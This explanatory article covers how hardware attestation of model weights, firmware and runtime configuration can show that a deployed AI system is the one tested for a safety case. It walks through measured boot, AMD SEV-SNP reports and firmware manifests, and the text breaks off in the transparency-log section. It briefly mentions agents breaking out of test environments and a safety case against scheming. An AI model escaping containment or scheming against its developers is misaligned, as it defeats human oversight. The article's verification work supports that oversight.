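# Attestation of model weights, firmware and runtime configuration as evidence in AI safety cases

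## What a safety case needs to know about the system it covers

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. Engineers write them for nuclear plants and aircraft, and since 2024 researchers, AI companies and a government institute have been working out how to write them for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models. Much of the evidence comes from tests, and a test runs on one copy of a model, on one kind of machine, with one set of settings. In remote attestation, a machine's hardware signs a record of what the machine has loaded, and a distant party checks that record. This offers a way to find out whether the system in use is the one the developer tested.

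Under the UK AI Safety Institute's definition, which Anthropic adopted for the safety case sketches it published in 2024, a safety case must make the case that a system is "safe for a given application in a given environment". A safety case for a chatbot behind a filter therefore does not cover the same model without the filter, and somebody has to be able to tell which of the two is running.

### Claims, arguments and evidence

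A claim is a statement about the system that could be true or false. Evidence is a fact, such as a test result, that the developer offers to support a claim. The argument is the reasoning that leads from the evidence to the claim. A defeater is a reason to doubt the claim, the evidence, or the argument.

*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) uses the example of a claim that a model lacks a dangerous ability. The top claim is that deploying the system poses no unacceptable cyber risk. It is supported by two smaller claims, that the model would not give real help to people carrying out conventional cyberattacks, even with its safeguards removed, and that it poses no risk of novel ones. Suppose testers set the model a series of break-ins on a practice network and it fails them all. Those failures are evidence, and the argument might be that real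 attacks are harder than the practice ones and the testers tried hard to draw the ability out, so the model would fail at real attacks too. One defeater is that the testers wrote poor prompts. Another is that they tested a different model from the one customers get.

The second defeater is easy to miss because safety cases can leave the step it attacks unstated. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), who come from the older field of safety engineering, object in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that the template behind this example puts evidence directly under the claim about novel attacks, with no argument in between. That argument would have to include the premise that the system tested is the system deployed.

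Doubt about whether the tested and deployed systems are the same can substantially lower confidence in the whole safety case. Barrett and colleagues calculated that being 95% sure of a seven-component fragment of the cyber case requires being 99.3% sure of each component (0.993^7 ≈ 0.95). Adding an eighth component, "same system", at 90% confidence lowers confidence in the whole to about 86%. This calculation assumes that the components are independent and that the case needs every one of them. Barrett and colleagues caution that a case with several separate lines of support might do better, but separate lines of testing would not help much here because a doubt about identity tends to affect every test at once.

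How much a given change matters depends on the kind of argument. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) sorts the possible arguments into four categories, including inability, control and trustworthiness. In an inability argument, the model cannot cause a catastrophe. In a control argument, it could, but measures around it prevent this, and in a trustworthiness argument, it could but can be relied on not to. An inability argument that holds "even with safeguards removed" rests mostly on the model itself, so a later change to a filter does not undermine it, though the same change may invalidate a control argument.

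### Where safety cases for frontier AI stand

The United Kingdom formally introduced the safety case for its nuclear industry in 1965, according to Feakins and colleagues. Other fields have since adopted it, including automotive engineering, healthcare and high-rise building safety.

Plans to use safety cases for AI spread quickly. The UK's AI Security Institute, then called the AI Safety Institute, made them a research agenda in 2024, and Anthropic and Google DeepMind wrote them into their safety frameworks. Finished cases are much rarer. Anthropic described its 2024 texts as sketches of an argument's structure and estimated that a full case could run to hundreds of pages. Google DeepMind has published a case that a model is unable to scheme, meaning to pursue hidden aims against its developers. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) reports an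 examination of that case by outside reviewers.

OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* on 28 September 2026, after a summer in which its agents had broken out of their test environments. It wrote that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation, ideally a safety case, before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for completing tasks. OpenAI called the safety case standard an "aspirational north star" and conceded that matching the rigour of aviation or nuclear power would be hard, because new behaviour emerges at each level of capability. The Indian Express pointed out in *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* that the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not internal or external deployment.

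Some of OpenAI's training safety guidelines depend on knowing exactly what ran. *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article by 卜 on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, reports that someone from another team must write a dissent that looks for holes in the safety case, and that each senior reviewer can veto the run. Auditors must have enough access to check the case's claims. If a new problem, such as a security flaw, might invalidate the case, OpenAI is to start a plan for pausing all the affected runs. To do this, it needs a list of the runs that use the flawed component. OpenAI also wants to keep transcripts of what its agents do in storage that nobody can rewrite. This protects the transcripts, but somebody still has to tie each one to a particular set of weights.

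In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz welcomed the list as far ahead of present practice but doubted that even full compliance would make a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. By 18 November, in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI counted safety cases among the processes it had introduced. Seven weeks is a short time to turn an aspiration into a working method, so the term probably refers to documents like those from September, not to anything a nuclear regulator would recognise as a safety case.

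The law requires less. OpenAI addresses its duties under California's frontier AI statute and the EU's code of practice in a separate document, the Frontier Governance Framework. Its May 2026 announcement of the framework listed risk assessment, model reporting and incident response among the contents, but did not mention safety cases. Britain has no frontier AI statute. A House of Commons committee criticised this in *Guardrails for growth* (2026), which lists ten gaps, including the lack of independent verification of safety claims and the absence of safety evidence before release. Companies apply different safety thresholds and judge for themselves whether they have met them, according to the Society for Computers & Law's summary, *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*. The committee wants a regulator with the power to demand independent verification.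 In practice, a verifier would have difficulty establishing that the test results a developer provides apply to the service it is running.

Feakins and colleagues also point out that in established practice a safety case is a "through-life" document, which engineers maintain from the first design until the system is retired, whereas much of the AI work consists of a single argument, made at release, that tests found nothing wrong. To keep a safety case accurate for years, engineers need some way to detect when the system has changed.

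### The parts that need identifying

**Model weights** are the numbers, often hundreds of billions of them, that training adjusts and that determine how a model turns an input into an output. They are stored in ordinary files, and developers routinely make altered copies, for instance by fine-tuning (further training on a narrower set of examples) or quantisation (storing each number in fewer bits to save memory).

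**Firmware** is the software that starts a device and controls it beneath the operating system. An AI server has separate firmware on its main processor, the graphics processors (GPUs) that do the model's arithmetic, the network cards and the controller that staff use to manage the machine remotely. Manufacturers issue new versions to fix faults and security holes, and a data-centre operator may install them without the model developer's involvement.

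**Runtime configuration** covers the settings that shape a running model's behaviour: the system prompt (standing instructions that come before the user's text), filters, sampling settings (which control how randomly the model picks each next word), tool permissions and network access. It can change in seconds without retraining.

Developers deliberately change the configuration between testing and use. In its November account, OpenAI favours training frontier models without live internet access and relies heavily on sandboxes, sealed environments that restrict what a program can reach. As a model gains broader access in deployment, the company relies more on the model's own alignment and on system-level controls. Sandbox tests therefore evaluate a system with different permissions from the one on a customer's computer.

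*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl et al., 2024) counts fine-tuning and the application of safeguards as development, alongside design and training. By that definition, a developer who adjusts a safeguard after testing is developing the system again, even if the company considers the change maintenance. The paper also treats deployment as a matter of degree. A company that offers its model only through an online interface controls the configuration, but it loses that control if it publishes the weights, and its safety case can then rely on very little besides the weights.

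### Hashes, signatures and what they rest on

A **hash function** computes a short, fixed-length value, called a digest, from a file of any size. In practice, changing one bit of the file produces a completely different digest. Nobody knows a feasible way to construct two files with the same digest under a sound modern hash function, so anyone can check whether two large files are identical by comparing their digests.

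A **digital signature** uses a pair of keys. The signer signs a message with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can check that the holder of the secret key signed exactly that message. The check does not show that the message is true or that the signer kept the secret key safe.

The **root of trust** is the hardware or first code to run that people have to assume behaves correctly, because nothing beneath it checks it. It is typically a small program that the manufacturer builds permanently into the chip, together with a secret key.

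The **trusted computing base (TCB)** is all the hardware, firmware and software whose failure would make the signed record worthless. Security engineers try to keep it small because each added component could contain a bug that does the same, but this is hard in an AI server.

A **trusted execution environment (TEE)** is a part of a machine that the hardware can attest to and isolates from the machine's operator. This matters for safety cases because the operator is often the party being examined. Without that isolation, a company with full control of a server could alter a program after the hardware had recorded it.

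### Who made it, has it changed, and is it running?

*Provenance* concerns who made a component. A signature is the usual proof: the chip maker signs its firmware, the developer signs its weights.

*Integrity* concerns whether anyone has altered the component since its maker released it. To check this, one computes the component's digest and compares it with the digest the maker published. Makers usually sign the digest, so a single check often settles both provenance and integrity, and people confuse the two. If a file matches the digest on a download page but nobody knows who wrote the page, the file passes the integrity check but its provenance is still unknown.

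*Attestation* provides evidence of what a given machine is running now, based on what it loaded. The hardware computes digests of components as they load and signs the digests in an attestation report.

A model's weights can pass provenance and integrity checks even when attestation fails. For example, the right weights may be stored unaltered on a server's disk, with a valid signature, while the server uses another file to answer customers. A good attestation report also doesn't settle whether earlier tests apply to the model being served. A developer can compress its own model, sign the compressed copy, load it and attest to it truthfully, and every check will pass even though nobody has tested that copy.

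### Server A and server B: an invented example

Imagine a developer that tests a model on server A in March and includes two results in its safety case. The model has a filter that scores each request from 0 to 1 for how harmful it looks and blocks those at or above a set threshold. For the first result, testers switched the filter off and gave the model a range of hacking tasks, nearly all of which it failed. For the second, they switched the filter on and sent harmful requests, and it blocked 98% of them. In June, the developer serves the model to customers from server B.

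| | Server A, March | Server B, June |
|---|---|---|
| GPU firmware | the version current in March | a newer version |
| Weights | the 16-bit original | a 4-bit copy |
| Filter threshold | 0.5 | 0.7 |

A comparison of digests quickly shows that all three items differ, but not which of the March results still count. If any difference voided the tests, the developer would have to repeat them all after each firmware patch, and would have a reason to put off security updates. So one has to check what each result depends on.

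The testers got the hacking result with the filter off, so it depends on the weights and the new threshold cannot affect it. A 4-bit copy stores the weights less precisely than the original and is usually somewhat less capable, in which case the claim that the model cannot hack would still hold. The safety case should state the assumption that this copy is no more capable than the original and offer some evidence for it, perhaps by rerunning part of the test. New firmware is unlikely to make a model that fails at hacking succeed. It matters more because GPU firmware is part of the trusted computing base, so a flaw in it would cast doubt on anything server B reports about itself.

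The 98% figure no longer applies, because with a higher threshold the filter lets through requests that it stopped in March. If the filter reads only the user's request, and the developer kept the March scores, the developer can calculate the new figure without running the model. If the filter also reads the model's replies, somebody has to run the test again, because the 4-bit copy may produce different replies.

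Only someone who knows about the three changes can reason this way. A data-centre operator may have updated the firmware overnight, or an engineer may have raised the threshold after customers complained about refusals, and the safety case on file would still describe server A. An outside auditor has to rely on the developer's account of what changed. The auditor could get the list of differences by comparing an attestation report from server B with one the developer had kept from server A, provided that the hardware measured all three items. Hardware commonly measures firmware, but it measures weights or a filter threshold only if someone has set it up to do so.

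## How hardware measures software and signs the result

An auditor cannot rely on server B's operating system to report what software is running, because an operator could have altered the operating system to report falsely. *Measured boot* addresses this by starting the record before the operating system loads. Each program in the startup sequence computes a digest of the next program, stores the digest where neither program can overwrite it, and only then runs the next program.

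### Measured boot

When a server starts, the processor first runs a small program in read-only memory. This program loads the firmware, the firmware loads a bootloader, and the bootloader loads the kernel, which is the core of the operating system. *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* (Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, 2023) describes a similar sequence, in which each program, once measured, measures the next. The read-only program that runs first is the root of trust.

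The measurements go into a register, often in a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security component common in servers and PCs. A TPM does not inspect software itself, so other programs have to send it the values. They cannot write a value of their choice into the register. They can only *extend* it, which means that the TPM computes

new value = H(old value || measurement)

where H is a hash function and || means joining two values end to end. The register starts at zero when the machine powers on, and it stays the same length however many measurements go in.

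Real digests are too long to work through by hand, so every value in this example has three digits. H joins two values into a six-digit number and returns the remainder after division by 997. The firmware's measurement is 412, the bootloader's is 085 and the kernel's is 631.

1. The register holds 000. The read-only program extends it with 412, and 000412 leaves a remainder of 412.
2. The firmware extends it with 085, and 412085 leaves 324.
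3. The bootloader extends it with 631, and 324631 leaves 606.

Anyone who knows that the approved boot ends at 606 can spot a different one:

| Boot | Measurements, in order | Final value |
|---|---|---|
| Approved | 412, 085, 631 | 606 |
| Bootloader changed | 412, 520, 631 | 914 |
| Bootloader omitted | 412, 631 | 870 |
| Kernel before bootloader | 412, 631, 085 | 701 |

The last two rows differ from the approved value, even though every component in them is genuine, because each step uses the previous result and the final value therefore depends on the whole sequence.

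Division by 997 would be useless as a real hash function. After the changed bootloader, the register holds 759, and an attacker who built a kernel with the measurement 323 would bring it back to 606. A secure hash function makes building such a kernel infeasible.

Suppose the changed bootloader is malicious. It can send the register a false measurement of the kernel, or none at all. But the firmware added 520 before the bootloader ran, and the bootloader cannot remove it. Restarting the machine would clear the register, but the read-only program would then run first and the measuring would begin again.

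### Replaying the event log

A final value of 914 shows that something differs from the approved boot, but not what. Machines therefore also keep an *event log*, which lists the measurements in order with the component each belongs to. The log is stored in ordinary memory, where software can edit it.

To check the log, a verifier replays it from zero, applying the update rule to each entry in turn, and compares the result with the register value that the hardware signed. If the operator of the altered machine replaces 520 with 085 in the log, the replay ends at 606 instead of the signed 914, so the verifier rejects the log. If the values match, the verifier can compare each entry with its reference value, the measurement that the approved component should produce. The replay checks only the measurements, so a label such as "bootloader, version 2.1" beside an entry could still be wrong.

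A log also keeps the list of reference values short. Three components with four approved versions each can produce 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 different final values, but a verifier with the log needs only the 12 individual measurements.

### Secure boot and auditors' attestations

*Secure boot* is a different mechanism that often runs on the same machines. Each program checks the signature on the next one and starts it only if an approved key made that signature. Measured boot doesn't block any program, so it will record malware and then start it. Secure boot by itself gives an outsider nothing to check, and it normally accepts any version the maker has signed, including an old one with a known security hole, unless someone has revoked that version.

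Among accountants and auditors, *attestation* means that a practitioner examines another party's statement, for instance about a company's security controls, and issues a signed conclusion. That conclusion is a professional judgement and may cover months of the company's conduct, whereas a machine's attestation report involves no judgement and covers only that machine. An auditor might well use a thousand such reports in reaching a conclusion, so a contract or regulation that requires "attestation" needs to specify which kind.

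### Who sends what to whom

Birkholz and colleagues wrote their architecture for the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes the internet's technical standards. The document, also known as RFC 9334, is informational and not itself a standard. Its vocabulary clashes with that of safety cases, because it uses "evidence" for an attestation report and "claim" for a single item in one. The main roles are as follows:

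- The **attester** produces the attestation report. In the invented example this is server B.
- The **endorser**, usually the manufacturer, vouches for the attester's ability to measure and sign, for instance by issuing a certificate for its key.
- The **reference value provider**, often also a manufacturer, supplies the measurements of approved components.
- The **verifier** checks the report against all of these and issues a signed *attestation result*.
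- The **relying party** decides what to do with the result. It might be an auditor, a regulator or a customer.

The verifier and the relying party each apply their own policy. A verifier might require one exact digest for the kernel but accept any firmware version above a minimum. The auditor, as the relying party, might then reject a machine that passed, because the safety case does not cover it.

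The attestation result can reach the relying party in two ways. In the *passport model*, server B sends its report to the verifier, gets back a signed result and shows it to anyone who asks. In the *background-check model*, server B gives its report to the auditor, who forwards it to the verifier and receives the result directly.

A passport suits a service with many thousands of customers because the verifier only has to check the server occasionally, but each customer has to decide how old a result to accept. A background check gives the auditor a result on request, but the verifier has to be available each time. A background check also gives the auditor the report itself, which can reveal sensitive details. Birkholz and colleagues warn that an attacker who knows a machine has weak firmware can target attacks better.

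The architecture lets one party hold any combination of roles, but some combinations would defeat the purpose of attestation in a safety case. If the developer runs server B, supplies the reference values and operates the verifier, the auditor must still rely on the developer's word.

An AI server also contains several attesters, because its GPUs have their own firmware. Birkholz and colleagues describe the same situation in a large network router, where one module collects the other modules' reports and passes them on with its own.

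RFC 9334 does not specify a format for these messages. *The Entity Attestation Token (EAT)* (Lundblade, Mandyam and colleagues, 2025), published as RFC 9711, a proposed standard, provides one. A token is a set of named entries about a device, written in either JSON, a widely used text format, or CBOR, a compact binary one. The entries include software measurements, the results of checking them, and the parts of a composite device. Another entry gives the state of the device's debugging functions, with five possible values from "enabled" to "disabled fully and permanently". A common format lets one program read tokens from many devices, but some hardware uses other formats. AMD's processors, for example, produce reports in AMD's own binary format. Even with a common format, what a measurement covers depends on the hardware that made it.

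### What an AMD processor measures

AMD's SEV-SNP (Secure Encrypted Virtualization with Secure Nested Paging) is a trusted execution environment that covers a whole virtual machine, a software-defined computer that shares a physical server with others. The server's operator controls the *hypervisor*, the program that creates virtual machines and gives them processor time. AMD assumed the hypervisor might be hostile, so the chip encrypts each virtual machine's memory with a key the hypervisor never has and detects attempts to swap or corrupt that memory. *AMD SEV-SNP* (Asad, McClurg and Woodhead, 2026) is a primer on this design, written for Confidential.ai, a vendor in this field.

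The AMD Secure Processor does the measuring. It is a small separate processor on the same chip, with its own firmware, and it starts before the main cores. As the hypervisor builds a virtual machine, it hands over the initial memory in pages of 4 KB, and for each page the Secure Processor computes

new digest = SHA-384(old digest || digest of the page's contents || address || page type || permissions)

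SHA-384 is a hash function with a 48-byte output. The formula, slightly simplified here, is the register update rule with more inputs, including the address where the code is loaded. Loading the same code at a different address therefore also changes the final value, called the *launch digest*.

According to Asad and colleagues, the pages measured in a typical launch cover the virtual machine's firmware, the Linux kernel, a small temporary file system, the kernel's command line (the options it starts with) and the initial state of the virtual processors. The launch digest therefore changes with the number of virtual processors, even if the software is the same. For a few pages, the digest includes the address but not the contents. One of these pages holds keys that the Secure Processor creates for each virtual machine, so measuring its contents would change the digest at every launch.

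The launch digest does not cover whatever the virtual machine loads after it starts, such as files on disks and downloads from the network. The weights of a large model are normally loaded this way. One remedy is to put a digest of the whole disk on the kernel's command line, which the launch digest covers, and have the kernel check every block it reads from the disk. The launch digest then covers the disk indirectly.

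SEV-SNP keeps no event log of the launch, so the verifier has only one value to compare. Somebody has to compute the expected value beforehand from the same files. If the verifier builds those files from source code, they must match the deployed ones byte for byte, and a timestamp embedded in one program is enough to cause a mismatch.

### What is in the report

Software inside the virtual machine requests a report from the Secure Processor over an encrypted channel. The report is about 1 KB long. Its signature covers all the other fields, but some of their contents come from elsewhere:

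| Field | Contents | Where the contents come from |
|---|---|---|
| MEASUREMENT | Launch digest | Secure Processor |
| POLICY | Rules for this virtual machine, such as whether to allow debugging | The virtual machine's owner, at launch |
| REPORT_DATA | 64 bytes of free data | Software in the virtual machine, with each request |
| HOST_DATA | Free data | Hypervisor, at launch |
| VMPL | Privilege level of the software that asked for the report | Secure Processor |
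| Four TCB fields | Security versions of the Secure Processor's firmware and the main cores' microcode | Secure Processor, though the hypervisor can influence REPORTED_TCB |
| PLATFORM_INFO | State of the machine, such as whether a memory check at start-up finished | Secure Processor |
| Two mitigation fields | Fixes for known flaws, active at launch and active now | Secure Processor |
| CHIP_ID | A value unique to the chip | Secure Processor |

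If a hostile operator put "weights: approved" in HOST_DATA, the signature would still be valid, but it would prove only that the hypervisor supplied those words.

The POLICY field matters as much as the measurement. If the policy allows debugging, the operator can have the Secure Processor decrypt the virtual machine's memory, so a correct launch digest offers little protection.

The CURRENT_TCB field records the versions the machine is running now, and LAUNCH_TCB records those it was running when the virtual machine started. COMMITTED_TCB sets the minimum versions the machine can run, and REPORTED_TCB determines the signing key. AMD's *SEV Secure Nested Paging Firmware ABI Specification* (2025) gives the example of a server with firmware version 1.51.1 whose operator provisionally installs 1.51.21. Until the operator commits the new version, the server can return to 1.51.1, and the Secure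 Processor will not derive a signing key from any security version above the committed one. Otherwise an operator could install a security fix, collect a report signed with the fixed version's key and then remove the fix.

### The signing key and AMD's root

The Secure Processor signs the report with the *Versioned Chip Endorsement Key* (VCEK), which it derives from secrets fused into the chip at the factory and the security versions in REPORTED_TCB. Two chips with identical firmware have different keys, and a chip gets a new key when its security version changes.

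AMD issues a certificate for each VCEK so that a verifier has a reason to trust it. AMD's root key signs an intermediate key for each processor family, and the intermediate key signs the VCEK certificates. In the IETF's terms, AMD is the endorser.

Tying the key to the firmware version limits the damage from old firmware. Suppose attackers find a hole in version 5 that lets them sign false reports, and AMD repairs it in version 6. The attackers cannot derive the version 6 key from the version 5 key, so a verifier that requires version 6 will reject their reports. However, a hole in version 6 could expose the older keys as well, because AMD specifies that the VCEK can be computed for any version up to the current one, so that secrets can survive an update. Asad and colleagues write that the key for one version does not help anyone compute the key for another, but AMD's specification contradicts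 this for older versions. In both cases, the verifier's remedy is to raise the minimum version. None of this helps if the chip's fused secrets leak, as has happened with some first-generation chips.

AMD offers the *Versioned Loaded Endorsement Key* (VLEK) for cloud providers that do not want outsiders to identify individual chips. The key comes from a secret that AMD keeps for each provider. According to the Linux kernel documentation's *The Definitive SEV Guest API Documentation*, software in the virtual machine can choose whether the VCEK or the VLEK signs its report, although AMD also lets the hypervisor rule out the VCEK. With a VLEK, an auditor learns that a genuine AMD chip at that provider signed the report, but cannot tell whether two reports came from the same chip. This is a drawback if the safety case covers particular machines.

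### The verifier's checks, in order

Asad and colleagues set out a procedure that amounts to the following:

1. Read the chip's identifier, processor family and REPORTED_TCB from the report. At this point they are only a guide to which certificate to fetch.
2. Fetch the matching VCEK certificate from AMD's online service, along with the certificates above it and the list of revoked ones.
3. Check the chain. The root key has to match a copy that the verifier already holds, each key has to have signed the next, and the certificates must be in date and unrevoked. The chip identifier and versions in the VCEK certificate have to match the report.
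4. Check the report's signature with the public half of the VCEK.
5. Compare MEASUREMENT with the reference value.
6. Check the remaining fields: debugging off, versions at or above the minimum, required fixes active, the right privilege level, and the expected value in REPORT_DATA.

Without the stored copy in step 3, an attacker on the network could supply a false root key and a chain of false certificates beneath it. Steps 1 to 4 establish only that a genuine AMD chip produced the report. A virtual machine with a backdoor in its kernel would pass all four, and it would also pass step 5 if its digest were on the approved list.

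The operator can also configure the chip so that reports contain zeros where the VCEK's signature should be. The verifier has to reject such a report, even if everything else in it looks right.

By the time a verifier rejects a report, the wrong software has already been running. SEV-SNP has an optional feature, the *identity block*, that can prevent this. The virtual machine's owner signs the expected launch digest and policy beforehand, and the Secure Processor compares them with the actual ones at the end of the launch. If they differ, the virtual machine does not start. This blocks unapproved software, as secure boot does, whereas SEV-SNP otherwise only records what was launched. The report also includes a digest of the owner's key, so the verifier can approve a key instead of keeping a list of every approved image.

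### Fresh reports and public keys

A report with a valid signature may be old. An operator could start the approved software on Monday, save a report, restart with different software on Tuesday and send Monday's report. To prevent this, the verifier sends a *nonce*, an unpredictable random number, and the software in the virtual machine puts it in REPORT_DATA. If a signed report contains that number, the verifier knows that the Secure Processor signed the report after the verifier chose the number. Timestamps could also work, but in many trusted execution environments the only clock is outside the protected area, where the operator might change it.

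A nonce shows that the signature on a report is recent, but Birkholz and colleagues caution that the signed values may be much older. If a virtual machine started in June and an auditor sends a nonce in September, the report will have a September signature on a launch digest from June. If an attacker broke into the running virtual machine in July, that digest would not have changed.

The auditor also needs to know that the machine in the report is the one answering its questions. Software in the virtual machine therefore creates a key pair for TLS, the protocol that protects web connections, and keeps the secret key in its encrypted memory. It puts a digest of the public key in REPORT_DATA, whose 64 bytes fit a 32-byte nonce and a 32-byte digest. When the auditor connects, it checks that the digest of the public key the other end is using matches the one in the report. If it does, and the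 secret key has not leaked, the connection ends inside the attested virtual machine.

The Secure Processor does not check what it receives for REPORT_DATA. A badly designed program could accept a key pair from the operator and submit the key pair's digest, and the operator could then answer the auditor from another machine. The launch digest lets the auditor rule this out if someone has examined the program it identifies and found that the program creates its own keys and never discloses them.

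REPORT_DATA can also hold the digest of a longer document, which the verifier receives separately. For example, software on server B could list its filter threshold and the digests of the weights it had loaded, then submit a digest of that list. The signature would show that software in that virtual machine had submitted the list, but the list's accuracy would depend on the program that compiled it.

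## Firmware provenance and the values a measurement is compared with

Suppose server B reports that its GPU firmware has a digest beginning with 7f3a. The digest identifies one string of bytes, but an auditor who has never seen it cannot tell whether the GPU's manufacturer wrote that firmware, how old it is or whether it has a known security hole. The auditor needs a reference value to compare the digest with, and has to know where that value came from. If the operator supplied it, the operator could have altered the firmware, measured the altered version and given the auditor that digest as the reference value.

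### The firmware in an AI server

The Open Compute Project (OCP) is an industry group whose members share designs for data-centre hardware. Its *OCP S.A.F.E. Program* page lists processors, GPUs, network controllers, accelerators and storage devices as parts that typically run updatable code. What an outsider can learn about that code varies from part to part:

| Firmware | What it does | What an outsider usually gets |
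|---|---|---|
| UEFI | Starts the main processor and loads the operating system | Digests in the TPM, from measured boot |
| Management controller | Lets staff restart, monitor and update the machine remotely | Often nothing, though some servers have a separate security chip that measures it |
| CPU security processor | Measures virtual machines and signs reports about them | Version numbers |
| GPU | Starts the GPU and controls its protected mode | A separate report signed by the GPU, if it has a protected mode and the operator has turned it on |
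| Network card | Moves data between servers | Depends on the card; some newer ones report digests if the server asks for them |

Under SEV-SNP, the launch digest covers a virtual machine's own UEFI firmware but not the physical server's, because AMD's design treats the server's firmware as part of the untrusted host. An auditor who wants to identify both also needs a signed report from the server's TPM.

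The CPU's security processor reports version numbers for its own firmware, not a digest. Two different files could have the same version number, so the auditor relies on the processor having rejected any firmware that AMD had not signed.

*A Framework for Continuous Remote Attestation in Confidential Computing Environments* (Spina, Warner and colleagues, 2026), a draft from the US research organisation MITRE and two companies, requires a separate report from each GPU in a machine. A server with eight GPUs therefore needs eight GPU reports, and if one GPU fails attestation, the whole server fails.

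### Snapshots and signed manifests

The easiest way to get a reference value is to measure a machine assumed to be good and keep the result, which engineers call a *golden value*. This takes minutes, needs no help from the manufacturer and works for any component the hardware can measure. Comparing later measurements with the golden value shows whether the machine has changed. But if somebody tampered with the firmware before the golden value was recorded, the verifier will keep approving the tampered version.

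With a *signed manifest*, the manufacturer computes the digest of each firmware release before shipping it and signs the list of digests. A match between a server's measurement and a digest on the list shows that the server has firmware the manufacturer released, whatever happened to the machine in transit.

*Concise Reference Integrity Manifest* (Birkholz, Fossati and colleagues, 2026) defines CoRIM, an IETF manifest format that is close to becoming a proposed standard. The draft is dated 1 November, and the working group is taking final comments on it. A CoRIM file contains one or more *tags*. One type describes hardware and firmware modules, another describes software, and a third lists the tags active at a given time, which lets a manufacturer retire old values. The file can also have a validity period. Reference values can describe an undesired state as well as a desired one, so the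 format can also hold a list of digests that verifiers should reject.

No single company knows every component of a server, so the CoRIM draft lets each company supply values for its own components. The verifier records whose value matched each item in the attestation report. The creator of a signed manifest has to sign it, and others may sign it too.

CoRIM files can also hold *endorsements*, which are facts the machine cannot measure about itself, such as test results. An endorsement may be conditional. For example, a laboratory could state that if the firmware's digest is 7f3a…, the laboratory has reviewed that firmware. A safety case could use such a statement directly.

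If several parties can supply values, the verifier needs a rule about who may supply which. Spina and colleagues require the platform's vendor to set the values for the kernel, the operating system and the monitoring software. They also require verifiers to stop customers from overriding those values, for instance by giving vendors and customers different signing keys. The rule is meant to guard against a malicious insider at the customer. In a safety case, the customer may be the AI developer, and the same rule would prevent it from approving a kernel it had altered.

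CoRIM has no ready-made tag for model weights. *From Trust Assumptions to Trust Evidence*, Trzupek's slides for the security company DigiCert, lists reference-value formats for weights among the gaps that standards bodies still have to fill.

### Minimum versions against rollback

As with secure boot, a signature check does not keep out an old release with a known security hole. An attacker who controls a server can install one, and it will match the old manifest perfectly. This is a *rollback attack*. The usual defence is a *security version number*, which the manufacturer raises only when a release fixes a security hole:

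| Release | Change | Security version |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | First release | 1 |
| 1.1 | Faster start-up | 1 |
| 1.2 | Fixes a security hole | 2 |
| 1.3 | Supports new memory chips | 2 |

A verifier that requires a security version of at least 2 rejects releases 1.0 and 1.1 and accepts 1.2 and 1.3. It will also accept release 1.4, which the manufacturer has not written yet, so a security team can install fixes without waiting for a new list of digests. However, an auditor can't use this check to confirm that server B matches server A, because it doesn't distinguish release 1.2 from 1.3. The auditor probably needs a minimum version to decide whether to believe the attestation report and an exact digest to decide whether the March tests apply, both of which CoRIM can express.

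Spina and colleagues require minimum versions for both CPU and GPU firmware. In their scheme, a platform that fails this check loses its trusted status at once, without an intermediate warning.

Chips can also block old firmware themselves. In a common design, the manufacturer or operator burns fuses inside the chip to record the minimum version, and the chip does not run anything older. A burnt fuse cannot be restored, so the operator cannot return to a version below that minimum, even if the new release is faulty.

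### Build provenance and reproducible builds

A signed manifest identifies the file that a manufacturer released, but not what went into it. In 2020, investigators discovered that intruders had inserted a backdoor into SolarWinds network-management software while the company's build system was compiling it. SolarWinds had signed and distributed the result, so customers who checked the signature found it valid.

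SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), a framework from the Open Source Security Foundation, covers this step. The build system issues a record called *provenance*, which contains the digest of the finished file and identifies the build service, the instructions it followed and, ideally, the exact revision of the source code. SLSA has three main levels for builds:

- At level 1, the record has to exist.
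- At level 2, a hosted build service has to generate and sign it.
- At level 3, the service also has to isolate builds from one another and keep its signing key out of reach of the developer's build instructions.

A developer would find it very hard to forge a level 3 record, but anyone who relies on the record has to trust the build service. The build levels do not grade the source code, so a backdoor that a programmer had written into the source would pass through a level 3 build.

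A *reproducible build* removes the need to trust the build service. The publisher releases the source code and specifies the exact compiler and libraries, and anyone who repeats the build gets the same file, byte for byte. If ten separate groups get the published digest, an intruder who tampered with the build would have had to compromise all ten, or something they share, such as the compiler. Outsiders can repeat the build only if they have the source, which manufacturers seldom publish for GPU firmware.

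Tinfoil, a company that serves AI models from confidential virtual machines, combines a reproducible build with a signed build record:

1. Tinfoil puts a configuration file in a public repository. The file fixes the version of the virtual machine's image, which outsiders can rebuild byte for byte.
2. An automated workflow on the code-hosting site GitHub calculates the measurements that the processor should report when it launches this release.
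3. The workflow signs these values with a certificate issued to the workflow itself, not to an employee, and adds them to a public log run by the open-source project Sigstore.
4. A customer's software fetches the attestation report from the running machine, checks it against AMD's root key and compares the measurements with the logged values.

Tinfoil also pins the version of the virtual machine's UEFI firmware and logs each build. The pipeline does not cover the firmware of AMD's security processor or NVIDIA's GPUs, for which customers still depend on the manufacturers.

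Tinfoil's request router looks up the latest release of each model's repository and accepts machines that match it. This keeps the service up to date, but a safety case covers the release that somebody tested. An auditor would have to pin that release and reject later ones until someone had assessed the changes.

### Transparency logs

A manufacturer under pressure, or an intruder with its signing key, could sign a special firmware release for one customer. The customer's verifier would accept the signature, and nobody else would see the file. A transparency log makes this harder. It is a public record that its operator can add entries to, but nobody can remove an entry unnoticed. If verifiers accept only logged values, the special release's value has to be in the log, where others can see it.

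The log's operator hashes the entries in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, and continues until one digest, the *root*, is left. With four entries a, b, c and d:

root = H( H( H(a) || H(b) ) || H( H(c) || H(d) ) )

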